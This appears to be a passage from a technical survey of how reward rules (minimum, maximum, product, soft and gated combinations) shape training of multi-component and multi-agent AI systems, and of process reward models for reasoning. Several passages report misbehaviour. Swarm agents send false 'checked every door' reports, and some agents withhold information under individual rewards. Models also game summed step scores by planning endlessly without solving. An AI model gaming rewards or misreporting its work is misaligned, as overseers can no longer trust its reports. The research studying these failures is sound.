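| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.9997 | 0.0016 |

At p = 0.8, improving one component raises the expected reward about 250 times as much under the minimum rule as under the maximum rule. At p = 0.1, it raises it over 6,000 times as much under the maximum rule. So with pass-or-fail scores, the minimum rule gives almost no signal when the components usually fail, and the maximum rule gives almost none when they usually pass. If the components share weights and all improve together, the gain is five times as large under both rules, so the ratios stay the same.

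In group-relative training, the signal is weak when few groups contain both successes and failures, because only these mixed groups lead to an update. If all components must succeed, 96% of groups of eight attempts are mixed at p = 0.8, but only about one in 12,500 is mixed at p = 0.1. If any component's success is enough, 98% are mixed at p = 0.1 and about one in 390 at p = 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update from a rare success, giving a single success among eight attempts an advantage of about +2.6, but there is no update to enlarge if all eight attempts fail.

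Another way to strengthen a weak signal is to train on a transformed success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the rate at which a model solves a problem. When all five components must succeed, the logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum, so the gain for a component with success probability p becomes 1/p, regardless of the others' probabilities. If every component has p = 0.1, the gain is 10, compared with 0.0001 without the logarithm and 0.016 with a square root, which the paper tests as an alternative. The logarithm did better than the square root on a maze task and on school mathematics problems with the same training budget. Those experiments didn't involve teams, though, and no transformation can extract a signal when every attempt fails.

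The beginners' problem largely disappears if the checker grades each component on a scale. If a team's components score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the minimum still rises whenever the worst component improves a little. Beginners get too little reward to learn from when the minimum rule is combined with a checker that can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

### Softer minimums and maximums

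Softened rules give every component some of the signal. One family of them is the power mean, which raises each score to a power k, averages the results and takes the k-th root:

power mean = ((s₁ᵏ + … + sₙᵏ) / n)^(1/k)

*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), which uses the power mean to estimate the value of moves in a search, lists its special cases. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and as k approaches 0 the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product. Very negative exponents approach the minimum and very large ones the maximum. For the website team:

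| Exponent k | −∞ | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | 0.4 | 0.446 | 0.579 | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.734 | 0.8 |

The geometric mean also solves the product's problem with team size, since ten components that each score 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9. With k = −1, the gradient is about 0.17 for the programmer, 0.23 for the test writer and 0.70 for the security reviewer. Scores must be above zero when the exponent is negative, and a single score near 0 pulls the mean down. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) and *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) also use power means with an adjustable exponent to train language models, but they average over the tokens of one answer rather than over components.

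The soft minimum is another option:

soft minimum = −T × log(mean(exp(−s/T)))

Here T is a "temperature" that sets how soft the rule is. A component's share of the gradient is exp(−s/T) divided by the sum of exp(−s/T) over all components. With T = 0.1, the website team's shares are about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, so the security reviewer gets most of the signal. With T = 1 they are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, which is close to a mean. The shares are equal at a tie, which removes the kink in the hard rule. At T = 0.1 the soft minimum is 0.503, compared with a true minimum of 0.4, and the gap is always at most T × log n. Flipping the signs inside and in front of the formula gives a soft maximum, with shares of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 at T = 0.1.

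Softening the minimum also helps early in training if the checker reports which components passed. Suppose each of the five components scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The hard minimum is 0 until all five pass. With T = 0.1, the soft minimum is 0.02 after one pass, 0.05 after two, 0.09 after three, 0.16 after four and 1 after five. The early steps are small, but group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0 and 0.02 produce updates about as large as rewards of 0 and 1. This division also magnifies the checker's mistakes by the same factor.

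### Gates and log-sigmoid rewards

A hard gate makes one component a precondition for the rest. For example, the website team's reward could be 0 if the security review scores below 0.5, and otherwise the mean of the programmer's and test writer's scores. Gates suit pass-or-fail requirements, such as that the code must run. A gate on correctness would have stopped the model in *What Broke & Why* from collecting bonuses on wrong answers.

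However, a gate can block learning on both sides of the threshold. With the review at 0.4, the reward is 0, and it stays at 0 if the review improves to 0.45 or the code gets better. At 0.5 the reward jumps to 0.75, but further improvement in the review does not increase the reward, whereas the minimum rule would keep rewarding improvement up to 0.7. The other two components also lose most of their training signal. If the review passes in 10% of attempts, only 19% of groups of eight contain the two or more passing attempts needed to compare one piece of code with another. A partial remedy is to reward the reviewer with its own score below the threshold, so that improvements there still raise its reward.

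Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a smoother way to demand several qualities at once. It applies to reward models that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. The difference between two such rewards, put through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), estimates the probability that a person prefers the first response. Wang and colleagues chose a reference response that counts as good enough and transformed each reward r like this:

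transformed reward = log σ(r − reference reward)

The transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that the output beats the reference. Adding the transformed rewards for several qualities is therefore equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent of one another for any given output, the product is the probability that the output beats the reference on all of those qualities. The same assumption makes a chain's probability of success the product of its components' probabilities of success.

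In the paper's example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, while another beats it with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The raw rewards total about 4.4 for both responses, because the second response's excellent score makes up for its poor one. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed sum clearly favours the balanced response.

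The gradient of a transformed reward is one minus the probability of beating the reference. In the unbalanced response, the gradient is 0.55 for the poor quality and 0.01 for the excellent one. When all the qualities are poor, the transformation concentrates the gradient on the worst one less than a soft minimum can. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 give nearly equal gradients of 0.8 and 0.95. This is arguably an advantage early in training, when every quality is poor and a hard minimum would ignore all but the worst.

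Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be both helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of the raw rewards. They tried nine weightings and reported the best. An output counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum produced more wins, both in training and in best-of-N selection with up to 191 outputs, and its outputs more often had similar scores on the two rewards. It did better even after little training, when the model had barely begun to exploit the reward models, so at least some of the advantage seems to come from requiring both qualities.

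The method depends heavily on the reference. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw reward. If the reference is too low, every output looks good enough and learning stops early, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. The reference also helps put differently calibrated checkers on a common scale, and the hard minimum needs a common scale too.

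Even a plain sum of rewards shifts some of the learning signal away from components that have nothing left to learn. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard method for handling several rewards, which adds them up for each attempt and then compares the attempts in a group. A component that scores 0.9 in every attempt adds the same amount to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes that amount. The same happens to a component that always scores 0.1, so the sum gives no more signal to components that consistently fail than to those that have mastered their task. The paper proposes reweighting the advantages by how saturated each reward is.

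### Training only the best module

If backpropagation can reach the components, a developer can update just one of them. In winner-takes-all training, also called multiple choice learning, several modules each make a prediction, and only the one with the lowest error is updated. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) traces the method to work from 2012 and 2016 on tasks with more than one plausible answer. Winner-takes-all training applies the maximum rule to modules without the noise of a shared reward, because the other modules' behaviour doesn't change.

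Suppose a module must predict which way a car will turn at a junction, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and half the cars turn each way. A single module that minimises its squared error predicts 0, a direction that no car takes. If two modules start at −0.1 and +0.2, and only the closer one trains on each car, the first trains on every left turn and the second on every right turn, so they end at −1 and +1. They specialise without being assigned a kind of turn, because the small difference at the start determines which cases each one trains on, and that training makes it better at those cases.

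If the starting values are unlucky, the same feedback leaves one module untrained. Suppose the two modules start at 0.2 and 5. The first is closer to both kinds of turn, so it wins every case and settles at 0, while the second stays at 5. Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues identified this problem in *Learning in an Uncertain World* (2016) and proposed a fix that later work still uses. The winner gets a weight of 1 − ε, and the losers share the remaining ε, which the researchers set to 0.05. The researchers also left out each prediction at random 1% of the time to give weaker modules a chance to win.

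In the example, the small updates slowly pull the second module from 5 towards 0. Once it gets below 2, it is closer to the right turns than the first module is, and the two then specialise as before. However, each specialist still trains a little on the other's cases, so with ε = 0.05 they end at −0.9 and +0.9 instead of −1 and +1, and with ε = 0.5 both end at 0. Another weakness, noted in *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions* (2018), is that modules that never win may still make predictions unlike anything in the data. A third module at the junction, for example, would get only the losers' updates and settle at 0.

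It is less clear how often modules stay untrained in practice. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) reports that this never happened in its experiments on motion in images, and *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) found no sign of it in audio experiments. Both papers attribute this to varied data and randomness in training. The second also suggests a simple check, counting how many validation examples each module wins.

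The risk may be greater in language models, where every module would naturally start as a copy of the same pretrained weights. Letzelter, Malard and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling*, warn that collapse is likely if several output layers start as identical copies. They instead add several adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to one frozen model, and give most of each update to the adapter that assigns the correct text the highest probability. To train the other adapters, they tried both Rupprecht's small updates and annealing, which shares the update in proportion to each adapter's probability for the correct text, raised to the power 1/τ, and gradually lowers the temperature τ. If two adapters give the text probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 0.5. *Compote* (2026) uses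 the same approach in recommender systems.

Letzelter and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of specialists. They translated half of a set of English image captions into French and trained two adapters on the mixture without labelling the languages. On new images, one adapter did better on about 89% of the French captions and the other on about 97% of the English ones. The pair scored higher than a single larger adapter on a measure of caption quality in French (0.464 against 0.411) and a little lower in English (0.722 against 0.756).

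These scores count each system's best caption, as judged against the correct ones. In ordinary use, no correct captions are available for comparison, so a system of specialists needs another way to choose between them. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026), which also trains only the best adapter for each example, uses each adapter's predictions to compute its uncertainty. *Compote* instead combines the modules' predictions into one and presents its method for doing so as its main contribution.

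Mixture-of-experts models face a similar problem on a larger scale. A small network called a router sends each token to a few of many "expert" modules, and only those experts process it and learn from it. The router selects experts before they process the token, whereas winner-takes-all training compares finished predictions. Still, experts that receive more tokens early get more training, become more useful and attract even more tokens. Developers commonly add a load-balancing penalty to prevent this. One standard form multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability that the router assigns to it, adds up these products and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if the load is even and 4 if one expert gets everything.

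Load balancing ensures that every expert trains, but it doesn't make the experts different. Letzelter and colleagues observe that experts in language models are often redundant and that researchers disagree about how much these experts specialise. In their image-captioning test, the winner-takes-all adapters scored 0.955 and the best mixture-of-experts version scored 0.926.

### Training on the worst part

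The opposite approach gives the largest update to the part that performs worst. Its best-developed form is group distributionally robust optimisation, which divides the training data into groups and minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. This uses the same arithmetic as the minimum rule, but applies it to groups of problems for one model rather than to components of a system.

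In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied a softened version to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how often at least one of eight attempts had recently succeeded, and regrouped them as the model improved. They multiplied the advantages of all attempts at a problem by its group's weight, which grows exponentially with the group's recent average loss, up to a cap. This is essentially the soft minimum with losses in place of scores.

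In a small study on a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group was about 34% with ordinary group-relative training and 39.6% with the weights. A simpler version reached 37.7%, but its weights became concentrated on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for the full method. In the main experiments, the share of problems that a model with 4 billion parameters solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 56.3% to 63.7%. The share rose by about five points for both a smaller and a larger model. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be too high.

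Attention to the worst group may not have caused the gains. Panaganti and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the weights unchanged and gives some groups of problems more attempts than others, with the same average number of attempts, and it did about as well. Weights also can't help with problems that the model never solves, because the advantages there are all zero and stay zero when multiplied. More attempts can help with these problems by making a success more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 8% with eight attempts and 28% with 32.

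Training whichever module scores worst keeps every module in training, unlike winner-takes-all, but it can waste updates on a module that has stopped improving. Suppose the recognition module is stuck at 0.4 because the robot's camera is too blurry, while the planning module is at 0.6 and could reach 0.9. A hard minimum would send every update to recognition. A soft minimum at T = 0.1 would give planning about 12% of the gradient.

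## Experiments with teams of agents

In the arithmetic so far, training can raise or lower each component's score independently of the others. But members of a team can also divide the work, pass results to one another or get in each other's way, and the reward rule affects all of these behaviors. A simulation of four foragers is one of the most direct tests of the minimum, mean and maximum rules.

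### Four foragers under three rules

Schossau and colleagues put four simulated agents in a room full of food. At the end of a run, all four received the same score, which was the minimum, mean or maximum of their individual food totals. The researchers tried two training methods and repeated every condition 40 times.

The first method was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of agents, copies those with higher scores more often and adds random mutations. The agents started in the corners of a room of 16 by 16 tiles and had 100 steps. Each agent could detect what was directly in front of it and hear the others beep. It could turn, wait, beep, move forward to collect food, or hand food to an agent in front of it. A population of 100 agents evolved for 50,000 generations. In one condition, each agent foraged with three copies of itself, and in the other, random members of the population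 foraged together. The researchers call these conditions group-level selection and inclusive fitness, after two theories of how cooperation evolves.

The second method was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that builds a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. To keep the table manageable, the researchers shrank the room to 8 by 8 tiles and the run to 50 steps, and let every agent see the whole room. An agent that tried to walk into another gave that agent one piece of food. Under central control, a single controller used one table to choose among the 256 possible combinations of the four agents' moves. Under separate control, each agent used its own table to choose among four directions.

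The minimum and the mean produced similar total amounts of food. With the genetic algorithm, groups of copies did best under these two rules, with no significant difference between them. With Q-learning under central control, both rules again beat the maximum. Central control also beat separate control under all three rules, perhaps because an agent with its own table has to learn from a score that mostly reflects what the others did. The statistical test required a p-value below 0.001, to allow for ten comparisons, so it could have missed a modest difference between the minimum and the mean.

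The rules differed much more in how the agents shared the food. Schossau and colleagues ranked the four agents by the food they held and measured how steeply the amounts fell from first to last. Groups of copies had nearly equal shares under the minimum rule and less equal shares under the mean, while the maximum concentrated the food in one agent. In an earlier version of the study, *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2022), the scale for one agent's food runs to 120 pieces under the maximum rule and to 60 under the other two. It is less clear whether central or separate control gave more equal shares in the Q-learning runs. In the 2025 paper, Schossau and colleagues credit "decentralized (group-level)" control, but elsewhere they use "group-level" for central control.

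The agents can give food away, which probably explains part of this pattern, because the minimum rule rewards gifts to the poorest agent and the maximum rule rewards gifts to the richest. Suppose the agents hold 40, 30, 30 and 20 pieces. If the first gives 10 pieces to the last, the minimum rises from 20 to 30, the mean stays at 30 and the maximum falls from 40 to 30. If the last instead gives its 20 pieces to the first, the maximum rises to 60 and the minimum falls to 0. The researchers also suggest that under the maximum rule, three agents may get out of the fourth one's way.

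Total food is a somewhat unfair test of the maximum rule, because that rule doesn't reward it. If the task required a single agent to carry as much as possible, the concentrated outcome would be the right one. The set-up also suits the minimum rule, because the agents have equal abilities and start from equivalent corners, so equal shares need not reduce the total. Foraging also carries no penalty, so the agents don't face the problem in the minimum effort game, where players hold back because their effort may be wasted if others do less.

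The experiment by Schossau and colleagues supports the claim that rewarding the minimum gave more equal shares than rewarding the mean, without a detectable loss of food. In their abstract, they make a broader claim, that equitable agents achieve higher individual outcomes than "agents pursuing purely selfish strategies". The experiment did not test this, because no condition rewarded an agent for its own food. Even the agents with separate tables trained on the group's score. If the totals are equal, the poorest agents gain what the richest lose under the minimum rule, and the average agent is no better off. The researchers leave open how the rule would work in a group with some selfish members.

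In a second task, agents cross an intersection and earn more the sooner they reach their goal. The minimum rule again gave more equal payoffs, and the group also did better, so the effect isn't limited to tasks involving food.

### When a team gains from specialists

Under the maximum rule, the foragers ended up with one collector and three helpers or bystanders. Whether a team gains from this kind of specialisation depends on how many tasks it has and how the reward combines them. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies teams that divide their effort among several tasks. One rule combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. Each rule can be the minimum, mean or maximum, which gives nine combinations. For each combination, the paper compares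 the best team whose members all behave alike with the best team whose members may differ.

Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to divide among four tasks. A task's score is the highest effort any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest task score. If all the agents divide their effort in the same way, they do best by putting a quarter into each task, for a reward of 0.25. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, every task scores 1 and the reward is 1, so specialising gains 0.75. The gain is the same if the reward is the mean of the task scores.

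If a task's score is instead the lowest effort that any agent puts into it, specialising never helps, because one agent that skips a task reduces its score to zero. Specialising also doesn't help if the reward is the highest task score, since all the agents can work on the same task. If a task's score is the mean effort across agents, specialising helps only when each agent has to pick a single task and the reward is the lowest task score. Four agents that behave alike then leave three tasks undone and get a reward of zero, while four specialists get 0.25.

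Amir and colleagues trained teams under all nine combinations, with nine random seeds each, and the gains matched these predictions. The theory also correctly predicted which combinations favour specialists in a simulation where agents move towards goals and in a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees. When the reward was the maximum within each task and the minimum across tasks, the chasers earned a reward only if they caught both escapees.

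This combination suits tasks in which every part must succeed, but one successful attempt is enough for each part. Suppose a website has four parts, each part needs one reviewer to find its vulnerabilities, and the site is safe only if all four parts are. A reward that takes the best review score for each part, and then the lowest of those four scores, encourages the reviewers to spread out. A maximum over all the reviews would be just as high if everyone examined the same part.

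Agents with identical network weights also learned to specialise once they could observe one another. The study measures only the gain from specialising. It doesn't show which of the nine combinations produces the most useful work, because a reward of 0.5 means something different under each.

### A swarm rewarded for its best answer

The agents in *s3* are copies of one language model and have no assigned roles, but they can send each other messages. Jha and colleagues give the whole team this reward:

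R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens used / tokens allowed)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Tokens are counted across the whole team, and the fraction of the allowance used can't exceed 1. A team that succeeds gets a reward of 0.875 if it uses half its allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it, while a team that fails gets 0. The researchers penalize token use only when a team succeeds, because otherwise a failing team could raise its reward by giving up early. The penalty depends on the fraction of the allowance used, so it doesn't grow with the size of the team.

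Ignoring the token penalty, a team of four with three correct agents earns 1 under this rule, whereas a sum would give it 3 and a mean 0.75. Jha and colleagues reasonably object that a sum rewards larger teams and that a mean encourages agents to work separately, but they didn't train a team with a sum, a mean or a minimum to test these objections.

The experiments instead compare a shared reward with individual rewards and several other controls. Each condition trained for 200 updates, and the researchers then tested four agents on 32 new problems, six times each:

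| Condition | Pooling private numbers | Maze search |
|---|---|---|
| Team before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Shared reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | – |
| Shared reward, no messages | – | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | – | 80.2% |

In the pooling task, the team has to produce a sorted list of its members' numbers. With a shared reward, the agents learned to send their number to everyone once, before reading any messages. The share of agents that read first fell from 20% to 0.4%. With individual rewards, that share rose to 48%, and many agents never sent their number. Agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent something, but their teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the failed teams contained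 an agent that had never sent a message.

The individual rewards also made teammates compete, which slightly confounds the comparison. In that condition, training compares all 32 agents that attempted a problem, including teammates. Without the token penalty, an agent that fails gets an advantage of −0.18 if one of the 32 succeeds and −0.26 if two do. Sending a number that helps a teammate succeed can therefore lower the sender's own advantage. This may explain part of the gap between 93% and 13%, and comparing each agent only with agents in other teams would show how much.

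The silent agents showed little sign of planning to withhold information. Their written reasoning mentions reward or credit in only 1% of turns, and in 47% of turns they plan to send their number. Interruptions seem to have contributed to their silence. Late in training with individual rewards, 54% of agents whose first turn was cut short by a teammate's message never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. The interrupted agents then read their messages and apparently never returned to the plan. This habit lowers an agent's reward when the reward is shared, but slightly raises it when rewards are individual.

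The learned exchange also worked in larger teams, but its advantage over individual rewards shrank as the team grew, as expected in a chain. It was 85 percentage points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. No method did well with sixteen.

In the maze, the agents search 391 rooms for an exit that can be in any of 27 places, and the first to reach it wins for the team. Results did not differ significantly between shared and individual rewards. Jha and colleagues explain that an agent can find the exit by itself, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. That explains why agents read reports but not why they send them, since a report helps only the agents that receive it.

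A likelier explanation is that the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning had already taught both kinds of team to announce which branch they would search and to report dead ends. Both started at 84.9%, and reinforcement learning added only 4.7 points with the shared reward and 5.7 with individual rewards. So the maze experiment shows that individual rewards didn't destroy the agents' existing habit of sharing information. The researchers didn't use the maze to test whether agents without demonstrations would develop that habit under individual rewards.

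Because one success is enough, the maze resembles the best-shot game, where idling can be the best choice. In these teams of four, though, idling would have lowered the expected reward. Late in training, an agent trained alone found the exit in about 39% of attempts. If four such agents search independently and each uses half its tokens, the expected reward is about 0.75, compared with 0.70 if one of them idles. With eight agents, one idler would raise the expected reward slightly, from 0.858 to 0.862, so larger teams trained with this formula might learn to leave some members idle.

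For the pooling task, a minimum rule would probably have failed at the start. Only about 3% of teams produced a correct list early in training. At that rate, about one in five groups of eight teams contains a success to learn from. A minimum rule would have required all four agents to submit the correct list, which would have happened even less often. Later, once most teams succeeded, a minimum rule could have discouraged the copying errors that some members still made.

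The experiments cover only these two tasks, with models of 0.6 billion parameters for pooling and 1.7 billion for the maze. Each condition had a single training run, so all six tests of each team used the same trained model. The tests show how much results vary by chance from one test to the next, but not how much they would vary with retraining. A gap of 80 points is unlikely to disappear with retraining, but the differences of a few points in the maze might.

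### How much a team depends on its weakest member

Whether a minimum rule is a good reward also depends on how much a weak member limits the team. Xu and colleagues measured this "short-board effect", named after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest board allows, in their five-role software team. They did not train or reward any of the agents. The team has to write the game Snake, and each of six required features counts for a sixth of the completion rate. The members work in a fixed order, except that the engineer and tester can alternate for up to five rounds. The best single model working alone completed 95% of the project, and a team using only the strong model, Qwen Plus, completed 100%.

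The researchers first built teams from ten different models, with the same model in every role. Below a certain level of model ability, completion fell to zero. Teams just below that level still produced a lot of code and used many tokens, and only teams of much weaker models produced little. Lines of code would therefore be a poor component score.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the team depends on each role by putting a weak model (Qwen1.5 32b) in that role and dividing the team's completion rate by that of the all-strong team. With a weak engineer, the ratio was 0. With a weak tester, the team completed less but wrote more code per token, because the tester sent the engineer fewer correction requests. A reward that heavily penalises token use could therefore be higher with a bad tester than with a good one.

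For teams with several weak members, the product rule multiplies these ratios. If two weak members each reduce completion to 80% of normal, the product rule predicts 64%, while the law of the minimum predicts 80%. The completion rates provide less evidence for the product rule than the number of teams suggests. The researchers weakened the product manager, then the architect, the project manager, the engineer and the tester, keeping each earlier member weak. Both rules make the same prediction for one weak member, and both predict zero once the engineer is weak. Their predictions therefore differ only for the teams with two and three weak members, which had about ten runs each.

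The product also predicted the teams' efficiency, including the improvement from a weak tester, and Xu and colleagues report consistent results with other pairs of models. They call the fit good but give no statistic for it, and all the teams worked on one small game.

If a team's performance is the product of its members' ratios, a minimum reward overlooks some useful improvements. Suppose one member's ratio is 0.5 and another's is 0.8. Raising the second to 1 lifts the product from 0.4 to 0.5 but leaves the minimum at 0.5. The researchers suggest strengthening other members when the weakest is hard to improve. The engineer is an exception, because when it was too weak for the task, no other member's work could raise the team's performance above zero.

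Teams can also fail to use their strongest member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), self-organised teams of language models underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told which member was the expert. The members tended to compromise between their views instead of following the expert, and the problem grew with team size. Compromising also made the teams more robust to adversarial input, so training a team to defer to one member could do harm if that member is wrong.

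### Reports that nobody scores

The studies of foragers, swarms and software teams each varied a different thing. Schossau and colleagues changed the reward rule and always shared the reward. Jha and colleagues changed who receives the reward and always based it on success, never on the lowest score. Xu and colleagues changed the members' abilities and didn't train them. Together, the studies give good reason to think that reward rules affect how agents divide work and share information, and some reason to think that fixed pipelines behave like products of their components. None of the studies trained a team of language models under both the minimum and the maximum rule, so they can't show which rule helps such a team learn better.

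These two studies also can't show what happens when one component is weakly checked. The simulator counts the foragers' food exactly, and the swarm's reward depends on an exact match with the sorted list or on reaching the exit. No agent in either study can raise its score by making its work look better than it is.

Nobody checks one kind of work in the maze, the reports that agents send each other. Reports that a branch was empty were never false when the sender had visited every room in it. When the sender had seen at most half of the branch, 13% of these reports were false because the exit was there, and 65% of the false reports still said that the sender had checked every door. The demonstrations contain almost the same sentence, so the agents may have been repeating a stock phrase.

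Teams in which an agent read a false report about the branch with the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Harder mazes may explain part of that gap, since longer searches leave more time for mistakes. Training with the shared reward reduced the share of teams in which an agent read a false report only from 12% to 10%, a change close to the margin of error. The reward applied to every message, but it depended only on whether someone found the exit, and most teams found it despite the false reports.

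## Scoring a chain of reasoning by its worst step

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps. The solution is a composite whose components are the steps, and it mostly behaves like a chain, because one wrong step can ruin the answer. The components share weights, since one model writes them all.

A process reward model scores each of these steps, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Step scores show where a solution went wrong, and they can be low even when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Zhang regards process reward models as a form of credit assignment because they split one verdict on the answer into credit for each step.

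### Ranking finished solutions

Much of the early work on process reward models used them for best-of-N selection, which needs a single score for each solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions by a version of GPT-4. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and compared this with using the lowest of those probabilities. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, the solution with the highest product was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the solution with the highest minimum, a difference of three problems. The minimum did slightly better when the researchers counted steps labelled "neutral" as wrong instead of right. They kept the product, though they noted that it is slightly biased against long solutions.

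In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) chose among 256 solutions by comparing their lowest step scores. They also replaced the human labels with automatic ones. To label a step, they had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times, and they counted the step as good if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that when a model is trained on labels like these, its score for a step estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose the steps of a correct solution score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95. The first score is low because most attempts at this problem fail, so the minimum mainly measures the problem's difficulty. The last score takes the whole solution into account, and in the paper's tests of such models, selecting by the last score yielded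 better solutions than selecting by the minimum or the product of the scores.

### Training on the sum or the minimum

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it, so a reasoning step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this summing is the main reason models learn to game step scores. Their method, PURE, instead gives a step the lowest score among itself and all later steps, except that steps after the worst one get no credit because they no longer affect the minimum.

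PURE achieves this by changing the rewards before the usual summing:

transformed reward = score × exp(−score/T) / (sum of exp(−score/T) over all steps)

The weights are the same as the components' shares under the soft minimum, so the lowest score gets the most weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the other rewards shrink to zero. The sum of the rewards from a given step to the end is then the minimum score if that step is at or before the worst one, and zero if it comes after.

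The last token of each step gets that step's transformed reward, and the other tokens get zero. A token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, so all tokens in a step have the same credit. Training compares this credit with a baseline computed from other attempts at the same problem.

Suppose a solution has two planning steps, a wrong calculation and a conclusion. The scorer gives good steps positive scores and bad ones negative scores. Before the comparison with other attempts, the credits are:

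| Step | Score | Sum | PURE, T = 0.1 | PURE, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| Conclusion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the step scores are summed, the first planning step gets a credit of 1.4 even though the solution fails. Another planning step with a score of 0.9 would raise the total to 2.3. Dropping the calculation and the conclusion would also raise it, from 1.4 to 1.7. The model can therefore get more reward by planning at length and never solving the problem.

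Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real training example with three "thinking" steps and six solution steps. The sum gives the thinking steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps negative credit, including two with positive scores. In another example, a model trained this way wrote seven steps about which trigonometric identities might help and never put in the numbers.

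Scoring by the minimum removes the reward for length, because an extra step can't raise the lowest score. It still rewards the model for avoiding risky steps. Without its last two steps, the solution in the table would have a minimum of 0.8 instead of −0.6. The model could also reach 0.8 with a correct solution, but only if it can find one.

Using the minimum also assigns the planning steps as much blame as the wrong calculation, at least at T = 0.1, the temperature that Cheng and colleagues used for training. PURE therefore loses some of the detail that step scores provide. At T = 1, the wrong calculation gets the most blame. Over many attempts, good planning steps should regain credit, because they also appear in successful solutions.

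Taking the minimum also penalizes a solution in which the model makes a mistake and then fixes it. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a step that corrects an earlier mistake to count as good, but the mistake itself still gets a low score, and so does the whole solution. A strict minimum could therefore discourage a model from trying an idea and backtracking, which Cheng and colleagues themselves describe as good for reasoning.

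### Results of the training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on the labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Some runs used only the step scores, and others only a check of the final answer. A third kind used step scores on every problem and also checked the answers to a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, using the minimum wherever step scores were involved:

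| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores plus 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When the reward summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, whether or not the reward included checked answers. By update 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When the reward used the lowest step score instead, training stayed stable for at least 200 updates. To reach the same accuracy on one of the tests, runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates as runs with checked answers alone.

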